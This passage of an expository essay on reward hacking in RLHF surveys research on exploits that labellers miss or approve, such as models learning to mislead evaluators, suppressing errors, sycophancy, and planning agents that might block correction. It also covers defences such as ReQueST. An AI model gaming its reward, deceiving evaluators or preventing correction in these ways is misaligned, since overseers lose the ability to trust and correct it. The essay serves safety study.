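Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and the later comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues supports this. The 2017 predictors had no shared pretraining, and in Gleave and Irving's reading of that paper, selection by variance saved labels in about three quarters of its tasks. Bigger ensembles might help with language models, but they would take a lot of compute. If the correlation kept growing at the same rate with each doubling,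 it would reach 0.5 at about 1,200 members. Summarisation may also be an unfavourable task, because it is so narrow that random comparisons may already cover it well.

More favourable results also come from tests on ordinary answers. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that predictions with lower uncertainty are far more reliable. This can hold on average even if a few confident predictions are badly wrong, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those errors.

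The broadest recent comparison is *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, which tested four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout a language model
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varied predictions
- a Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty grows as an answer's features depart from those in the labelled comparisons

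The researchers scored each method on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, by its rates of confident correct and confident incorrect predictions. They chose a weighting under which, for a reward model that is right 80% of the time, each confident mistake lowers the score about 2.3 times as much as a confident correct prediction raises it.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

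Following the advice to start from an existing reward model may make an ensemble worse at catching exploits. If that model overrates long answers, every member inherits the features behind the error, and the members may then agree on it. *RewardUQ* trained no policies against its reward models, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a penalty for that next step. Their reward model predicts a range for each answer's reward, and the policy learns less from answers with wide ranges. They claim in the abstract that this reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for the accuracy of reward predictions. On one safety dataset, the mean squared error on the half of answers with the least uncertainty was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the best competing method. They leave broader tests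 with a policy in training to future work. They set the width of the ranges using held-out data from the training distribution, and acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when optimisation moves the policy far from that distribution.

### Finding the exploits on which models agree

An exploit that causes no disagreement can still reach a labeller through ordinary sampling once it is common. By the earlier sampling calculation, this happens quickly for a behaviour that appears in a tenth of the clips. At the level that lists reached, half of all random pairs would have a list on only one side. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari results and Wolf and colleagues' iterated language-model experiment support this, since gaming diminished in both even though neither chose queries by disagreement.

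Random pairs are less useful when an exploit changes every answer gradually. If all summaries double in length, a labeller can only choose the somewhat shorter of two long ones. Comparing new answers with those of an earlier policy would let the labeller see the change, as in the methods of Hatgis-Kessell et al. and Wu et al.

Labellers could also judge the answers with the highest predicted reward, which would include exploits on which the reward models agree. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers and outscores everything else, it will be the top-scoring of 16 answers for about 15% of prompts. Labellers would therefore see it about 15 times as often as under random sampling, before the policy produces it often. However, many top-scoring answers are simply good, and labelling those reveals no exploit.

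Gleave and Irving tested a similar rule, which picked an ensemble member at random and selected the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward. This too was no better than random selection. But the comparisons came from a fixed collection of summaries, and no policy was optimising against these reward models, so there was little reason to expect exploits among the high-scoring summaries. The test also measured accuracy on ordinary summaries, and that accuracy can stay the same when an exploit disappears.

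Dandapanthula and colleagues provide stronger support, since labels on an optimised model's answers reduced gaming in their experiments. However, their envelope method did not simply select the highest-scoring answers, and it corrected the judge only once. Coste and colleagues likewise froze their reward models, and left open whether ensembles would help as much if labelling continued. A direct test of the reply would give labellers the top-scoring answers during training and count the labels needed to remove an exploit that every reward model favours.

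## Exploits that human labellers approve

Showing an exploit to a labeller helps only if the labeller gives it a low rating. Synthetic oracles usually do, because their labels are based on the true score. Human labellers judge by what they can see and have sometimes preferred the exploit.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the original algorithm, describes an early case. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People gave feedback throughout training, and the algorithm, as OpenAI describes it, selected the pairs on which it was most uncertain for them to judge, so apparently neither defence prevented the exploit.

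OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. More labels from the same camera would not have helped, because the false grasp looked like a real one from that angle. OpenAI gives no label count or success rate for the hand, so the case shows only that the failure can happen.

### What contractors rewarded in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues used a synthetic oracle for most of their results, but they also hired contractors to label clips, with a single run per game on the full schedule. Human labels produced a better agent than the oracle's labels only in Beamrider. The two did about equally well in most games, but human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

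Carelessness explains only part of this. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but when the researchers added errors to the oracle's labels at similar rates, performance hardly fell in most games, though it did in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors were also teaching something different from the game score, which explains the rest.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then find it worthwhile to drop the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit. The contractors may not be to blame in Breakout, since the guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their own contractors a year earlier put hitting the ball first in its list of good play. For Pong, that guide mentioned only getting the ball past a paddle, so if the 2018 contractors worked from the same text, the emphasis on hitting was their own.

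In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. A plausible reason is that the agent was rewarded for starting in the right direction, which it could do repeatedly without reaching anything. The researchers had expected human feedback to help in this game because people could encourage exploration before the agent scored any points.

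New labels kept coming in throughout these runs, so the researchers' conclusion that gaming persisted only under frozen feedback depends on how one classifies the runs. They attribute the behaviour mainly to a mismatch between the contractors' goals and the game's. That seems fair for the passive agent, which avoided death as the labels had trained it to do, but less so for the dropped ball, which lowered the score and which no contractor is likely to have wanted.

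Human labels still had some value in these games. In Pong, the agent trained on them improved significantly with more feedback. Labels that depart from the game score can even help when the steps people reward lead to the goal. In the 2017 experiments with Enduro, a driving game, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the true score with the same algorithm.

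### Faults that take minutes to appear

A labeller can also approve a fault because no single clip contains it. The endless Pong volleys that occurred when labelling stopped early are a good example, although this is an inference, since nobody reported showing clips of them to people.

The Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds. A clip from such a volley would show the ball in flight or the paddle returning it, and neither is bad according to the contractors' guide. A five-minute volley contains about 176 of these clips, each acceptable on its own, and the fault is that nobody wins a point in any of them. A labeller comparing two of them would probably call a tie. Labellers could express a preference for winning only if one of the clips showed a point being won, and an agent that never wins points produces no such clip.

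The reward model scored each step from only the last four observations, about a quarter of a second of play, which was even less than the labeller saw. Even a labeller who had watched the whole volley and objected to the repetition could not have taught the model to recognise it. At most, the model could learn to give a high reward when the ball passes the opponent.

### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a language model's output before and after training. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during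 which they could run it and write their own tests.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and sampled 250 questions per task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered it.

The models had 7 billion parameters and trained on three frozen rewards. One reward model for the reading task learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. Another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers noticed that people wrote roughly two simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

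| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed at random between the two answers.

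Lower effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version, 558 seconds against 540. The effect also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

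Training made the models better at the things evaluators check. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might cite irrelevant evidence or argue for one option and end up supporting the other. After training, it fabricated more convincing evidence and kept its argument consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, used fewer helper functions, and contained fewer of the obvious errors people look for first. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

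The study didn't update the rewards during training, so it didn't test continuing feedback. But the evaluators' verdicts are a fair guess at the next round of labels, and they suggest that labellers would often have approved the new faults. The guess is less reliable for comparisons than for single verdicts, because a labeller who saw two answers arguing for opposite conclusions might notice a weakness that neither answer reveals on its own. The study also used short time limits and didn't vary the evaluators' skill.

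### Labellers who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of such failures. In their model, a sequence of events $s$ produces an observation $O(s)$, and the labeller forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which events $s'$ lie behind it. If $G$ is the true value of a sequence, the comparisons reflect

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s'),$$

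which averages over everything the labeller thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policies with the highest expected $G_{\text{obs}}$, which need not be those with the highest expected $G$. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. From the robot hand's camera, a grasp and a near miss gave almost the same observation, so they had almost the same $G_{\text{obs}}$. The white lines made the observations different.

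One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log, and that can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a working installation is worth 6, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed and that suppressing errors lowers the value of an attempt by 1. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average if the assistant leaves errors visible and −0.5 if it suppresses them.

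After a hidden failure, the user sees an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried. If the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they estimate the value of an empty log at −0.6. If they also assume that every successful installation was done openly, suppressing errors appears to be worth 2.7 on average, and RLHF favours it over working openly. RLHF would favour working openly only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure behind an empty log above 83%.

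Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a trained policy that makes the labeller overestimate its performance by more than the truly best policy would, and looks better as a result. They use overjustification for a policy that makes the labeller underestimate its performance by less than the truly best policy would, but performs worse in reality. For example, an assistant might fill the log with detail that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical user takes a quiet log to mean that nothing happened. If the policy that RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not optimal by RLHF's measure, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults.

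A learning algorithm that knew the labeller's beliefs exactly could correct for some of this, but not in every case. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the labeller thinks the two cases are equally likely, comparisons reveal only the average of their values. The true values are 6 for success with errors left visible and 5 for success with errors suppressed, which average 5.5. Values of 1 and 10 have the same average, so no number of comparisons can rule them out, and a reward model that learned them would encourage the assistant to suppress errors. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the labeller's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

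Continuing feedback could help by teaching labellers how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how a policy behaves would give correct feedback even from a partial view. Such complete knowledge is unrealistic, but a labeller who had caught the assistant hiding errors in earlier rounds might learn to distrust an empty log. The 2017 rule of judging only the clip itself would prevent labellers from acting on that distrust.

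### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings may have contributed to sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour more agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that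 the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In this case, new human feedback from the model's intended users seems to have rewarded the fault. The evidence is weaker than an experiment because the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a test with the ratings removed. OpenAI also did not say how many of the ratings were for the updated model's answers, so the case isn't a clean instance of the 2017 loop.

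The same preference for agreeable answers may have weakened the checks before release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' verdict and released it. The company's release process included no test for sycophancy. It has since promised to add one, and to let such concerns block a release even when trial results look good.

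OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, partly from user feedback. Complaints about the model's general behaviour evidently contained information that ratings of single replies did not contain. A compliment can be pleasant in any one answer even if constant compliments are a bad habit, much as returning the ball is good play in any one clip of an endless volley.

### Why asking more often doesn't help

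Liu and colleagues present the usual statistical treatment, which assumes that each label is a noisy measurement of a hidden reward. That assumption fails when most labellers make the same mistake.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of labellers prefer an exploit to an honest answer. As labels accumulate, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the exploit's lead in score at

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If labellers recognise the exploit but 10% misclick, the exploit's lead over the honest answer is −2.2, and the reward model still ranks the honest answer higher. If 65% of labellers are fooled, the lead is +0.62. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.21 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000, so additional labels make the model more certain of the wrong ranking.

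Exploits that labellers approve also defeat selection by disagreement. Each member of the ensemble learns from a resample of the same labels, so their predictions for this pair converge on 65%. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the variance among those predictions roughly a hundredfold, and the selection rule then selects other pairs instead. Online training correctly fits the labels it receives, which pushes the policy further towards the exploit.

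Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that training can push evaluators' error rate past 50%, the point beyond which adding independent votes makes the majority less reliable. Suppose each member of a 101-person panel independently approves a wrong answer at the average rate for the first reading reward. Before training, that rate is 41.0%, and a majority would approve the answer about 3% of the time. After training, it is 65.1%, and a majority would approve more than 99% of the time. These panel results are only illustrative, because real questions vary in difficulty and evaluators share blind spots. For programs, the rate after training was 47.9%, just low enough for a large enough independent panel to be right more often than not. Whether more labels help therefore depends on how convincing the policy's wrong answers have become, which optimisation can change while labelling is under way.

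### A better view for the labeller

Showing labellers longer clips is the obvious remedy for the Pong volley. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Because judging time is roughly proportional to length, a two-minute clip would take about 70 times as long to judge as a 1.7-second one, so five hours of human time would yield around 80 comparisons instead of 5,500. Each label would also cover 1,800 steps of play without indicating which ones mattered. Mixing a few long clips with many short ones would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the reward model can take in more than four observations. Longer clips would not have exposed the robot hand, because the camera would have stayed in the same place.

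Labellers can instead receive more information about an answer's consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates these consequences before asking for a rating. In its main test, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. If the shopper wants an 8K television and none is on offer, the truthful answer leads to no purchase, scored 0, while a false claim that one of them is 8K leads to a bad purchase, scored −1, even though the shopper is happy at the time.

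When the evaluator rated the conversation immediately, training steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. When the evaluator first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement, both measures rose and utility ended above zero. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions were 8K, while the other admitted that none was.

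A 70-billion-parameter language model served as both evaluator and simulator in the main experiments, so the training results don't depend on human judgement. Liang and colleagues also report that participants in an online study did better with the hindsight-trained model and were more satisfied with it. They argue on theoretical grounds that errors in the simulator do little harm because the chatbot's words don't influence the simulator's predictions. But the words do influence what the shopper buys, so a policy might still learn to steer people towards purchases that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well.

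Lang and colleagues suggest two other ways to compensate for what labellers cannot see. Developers could mix many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones from people who see everything, or let labellers question the policy about what happened. The second option depends on truthful answers from the system under evaluation, and how to get them remains an unsolved problem.

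AI systems can also help labellers judge the outputs they are shown. Wen and colleagues list four kinds of help: splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques, and staging a debate between models. An assistant that wrote harder tests would probably have been enough to catch the program that passed all of its evaluator's tests. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tried them on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

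Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence about AI evaluators, though they involve no human judges. In *Evolving Penalties*, penalties written by a language model reduced gaming, but the policies in Raychev and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit even judges that reasoned before each verdict. When people rely on an AI assistant during training, the policy is optimised against the assistant as well as the people. If the assistant misses a fault that people also miss, its approval could make them accept the fault with more confidence.

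## Exploits that do their harm before they can be labelled

Even a labeller who recognises every exploit can only judge behaviour that has already happened. Online reward-model training therefore corrects an exploit only after the agent has tried it, and the labels may arrive hours later. This delay is acceptable when a mistake loses one game, but not when the first attempt does lasting damage. An agent that plans could make such an attempt without any warning in its earlier behaviour.

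### Planning an exploit without practising it

An agent that learns purely by trial and error usually finds an exploit gradually, which gives labellers time to notice it. An agent with a model of its environment can instead predict where different series of actions lead and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it considers 128 series before it acts, and 1% of all such series lead to an outcome that the reward model mistakenly scores above all others. The chance that at least one of the 128 leads there is $1-0.99^{128}$, or about 72%, so the agent will probably carry out the exploit at its first decision.

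The objection to relying on online training has five premises:

1. The agent can predict the results of actions it has never taken, and it picks those with the highest predicted reward.
2. The reward model overrates some outcome unlike anything people have labelled, and scores it above every outcome they would like.
3. The agent's search finds a plan that leads to this outcome.
4. The agent's predictions are accurate enough for the plan to work.
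5. Carrying out the plan once does irreversible harm, or stops people from correcting the reward model.

The objection applies even if every label is correct but expensive, the reward model trains alongside the agent, and the agent pursues only the reward model's score.

Experience with image classifiers makes the premise about overrated outcomes plausible. Searching for the image that a classifier scores highest as a Dalmatian doesn't produce a picture of a dog.

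An agent could also have a reason to prevent correction. Suppose the current reward model gives an exploit 10 points a day and ordinary work 2. Over ten days, the exploit earns 100 points if nobody intervenes, but only 28 if people correct the reward after the first day and the agent returns to ordinary work. An agent that scores all ten days with the current reward model would prefer a plan that keeps people from intervening. In Gauthier and colleagues' analysis, a policy that anticipates retraining avoids overrated answers, but it has no way to stop the retraining.

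It is unclear how serious the problem is. Reward models may generalise better as they grow, and the outcomes they score highest may be close enough to what people want. Developers could also penalise unfamiliar outcomes, though this has the drawbacks described earlier.

The damage from an exploit is the harm per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts before correction, and online training can't reduce that number below one. In a simulator, a single attempt does almost no harm, because the experimenters can reset the episode. Reward gaming there mostly makes the agent worse at its job, and developers have an incentive to notice and fix it. An agent with access to real systems can do harm that nobody can undo. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, according to an investigation by METR, a research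 organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Asking about behaviour before the agent acts

One defence is to ask people about simulated behaviour before the agent acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, which in the paper's experiments came from random exploration. An optimiser then searches that model for trajectories worth asking about, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the method retrains an ensemble of four reward models on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward models' predictions. The agent acts only after that, planning with the same environment model.

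Each query is the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the query has to be. ReQueST runs the search four times, with a different criterion $J$ each time:

- Disagreement, $J_u$, is the average KL divergence between each reward model's predicted probabilities for the three categories and the ensemble's mean prediction. Algebraically, this equals the mutual information described earlier.
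- High predicted reward, $J_+ = \sum \hat R$, adds up the ensemble's predicted rewards along the trajectory. It looks for behaviour that the reward models overrate.
- Low predicted reward, $J_- = -J_+$, supplies examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary training data may lack.
- Novelty, $J_n$, is the average distance from the trajectories already labelled. It helps early in training, when the estimates of uncertainty are poor.

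If all four reward models overrate an exploit equally, $J_u$ is zero, but the search for high reward can still find it.

### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using three random seeds and a program in place of the user. Their direct test of reward gaming was a navigation task on a square map. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, with the goal a short way up and to the right. A trap lay in the upper right corner. In the final test, the agent started in that corner and had to get round the trap.

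The reward models had learned from a few demonstrations of reaching the goal that moving up and to the right was good, and they extrapolated this past the goal. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

By the end, the reward models classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. A baseline adapted from the 2017 algorithm collected labels on the behaviour of a policy that pursued the current learned reward in the training environment. That policy rarely went near the trap, so the baseline's reward model did not recognise any unsafe state, and its agent failed 75% of the time in the test.

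The other tasks were a car-racing video game and handwritten digit recognition, where the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. Across the three tasks, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

These results depend heavily on the test environment differing from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the navigation and digit tasks in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Labels on real behaviour are more useful when the agent will stay in familiar situations, which is a reason to add hypothetical queries to online training rather than replace it with them.

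The perfect score on the navigation task is also weak evidence of how well the method works with a learned environment model. The researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, set $\lambda$ to zero, and let each query jump from the start to any point on the map. Queries could therefore include the trap even if the search had not found a route to it. In the racing game, where the environment model was learned, queries worked best when they were limited to what the model predicted was possible, because users would find unrealistic clips hard to judge.

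The researchers then removed one criterion at a time. Removing disagreement hurt results on the digit and navigation tasks, while removing the search for low reward hurt results most in the racing game. Removing the search for high reward, which is meant to catch gaming, did no harm on the navigation task. However, that comparison measured accuracy over the whole map, which can stay high even if a planner could exploit one small overrated area.

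### What the environment model can hide

If the environment model leaves out an outcome, no query can show it to a labeller. A ReQueST agent plans with the same model, so it can't deliberately aim for that outcome either, although it may reach it by accident. An agent that learned a more accurate model of its own could find plans that no query could show. The protection against planning agents is therefore strongest when the search for queries is at least as capable as the agent's planning.

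The environment model may also predict a harmless result for a harmful plan, in which case the labeller sees a harmless clip and approves it. Collecting data for the model can itself be risky, because random exploration may visit the states the method is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues point out that developers could use recordings of safe experts instead, or spread the risk over many tasks by reusing one environment model.

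*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena that contained three apples, and an environment model learned from their recordings to predict video frames. Two rounds of feedback on clips generated by this model took another 10 hours. In the second round, contractors judged trajectories selected for the highest or lowest predicted reward, so the method used no measure of disagreement.

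In a version of the arena with open edges, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors collecting data. When the researchers removed every unsafe recording from the environment model's data and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe.

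In another version of the task, the distance between two blocks in the arena set the reward sent to the agent, so a standard agent pushed them apart and largely ignored the apples. This reward tampering also prevented correction, because the reward stayed high whatever else the agent did, which kept it from learning. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it sometimes touched the blocks. The contractors had been told to give low scores near the blocks, so the test shows that feedback on imagined behaviour can discourage a known danger. It does not show that people would recognise a danger nobody had thought of.

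Rahtz and colleagues also note that the method relies partly on nearly unsafe situations. A person can safely record a walk close to an edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe instantly. Recordings of dropped plastic cups might help, if the environment model generalises from plastic to porcelain.

### Later ways of producing hypothetical queries

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta et al., 2023) replaces labels on every step with comparisons of whole trajectories. Its method, MoP-RL, takes its queries from the agent's planning. The planner starts with varied action sequences and repeatedly narrows them towards those with the highest predicted reward, so labellers see the plans that the current reward model scores highest. This saves human effort and avoids a separate search. However, the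 agent also acts in the real environment between rounds of queries, so it could carry out a harmful plan before anyone has judged it.

Generating queries by optimisation is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST with real users on the racing game, and each 50-step trajectory took more than three minutes to generate. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 trajectories, so the user had to wait about four hours while they were computed. They instead asked the user to drive inside the learned environment model for about five minutes, visiting dangerous places on purpose, and used clips from those drives as the queries.

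With the same type of label, these clips were more varied than ReQueST's and led to higher average returns, though the difference between the best models could be chance (p = 0.06). The best models did not differ in how often the car drove on the grass. It did so significantly less often only when users compared clips and also said whether each was safe, and these safer cars had lower returns. Performance declined only somewhat when the environment model's training data shrank from 600 recorded drives to 25, but it collapsed with 10.

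Letting a person generate the clips weakens the defence against gaming, because a driver visits only the dangers that come to mind. ReQueST searches for high predicted reward, so it can look for behaviour the reward model overrates even if nobody has thought of it. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest running a few rounds of optimisation after the human drives, which would restore that search with less computation.

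*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents *Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification*, or EARS, which uses no environment model. Language models first propose measurable features of the task, such as the number of critically ill people and the severity of a lockdown. Each imagined trajectory is a set of totals for these features, drawn at random from plausible ranges. One version asks about the pair of trajectories on which an ensemble disagrees most, as in the 2017 method, and learns a weight for each feature.

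When a known true reward supplied the labels, EARS needed about as few comparisons as a baseline that learned from real trajectories. But a harm that none of the features measures can't affect the learned reward, so a planner could cause it without lowering its score. The main evaluation also measured how closely the learned and true rewards agreed when ranking trajectories from policies trained on the true reward. That training doesn't push policies to exploit the learned reward, so close agreement doesn't rule out gaming.

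### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Another proposal would let a policy find exploits but keep it from learning them permanently. Developers would save a checkpoint of the policy, train it further on the current reward model, and ask people to judge the result. They would then correct the reward model, discard the new policy, and train again from the checkpoint, moving on to the next checkpoint only when people approve of the result.

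The policy that developers keep has never earned reward for an exploit that the labellers caught. This avoids having to recover an overoptimised policy, which Wolf and colleagues found difficult when they continued training from one round to the next. It also guards against the more speculative danger that a policy first rewarded for a harmful habit and then punished for it may learn to hide the habit instead of dropping it.

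The price is repeated training. If every attempt from a checkpoint had the same chance $f$ of producing an exploit, the average number of attempts needed would be

$$\frac{1}{1-f},$$

which is 2 when $f$ is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. In practice $f$ should fall as the reward model improves, and the number of attempts would give developers a rough measure of how easy the reward model is to exploit.

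Repeating the training until people approve of the result also favours exploits that they can't recognise. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a policy with an obvious exploit, 10% produce one with a convincing exploit and 30% produce one that behaves well. If labellers reject only the obvious exploits, a quarter of the policies they approve will contain a convincing one. Labellers can also miss rare failures. They would need to judge about 300 independent samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of samples, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

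Returning to a checkpoint restores the policy's parameters but does not undo the effects of its actions. The trial policy has to act before people can judge it, so if it acts on real systems, its first harmful plan takes effect before anyone can label it. Developers would have to confine each trial to a simulator or a well-isolated copy of the system. The simulator would need to be accurate enough for the exploit to appear, and the isolation would have to withstand a policy that may earn more reward by breaking it.
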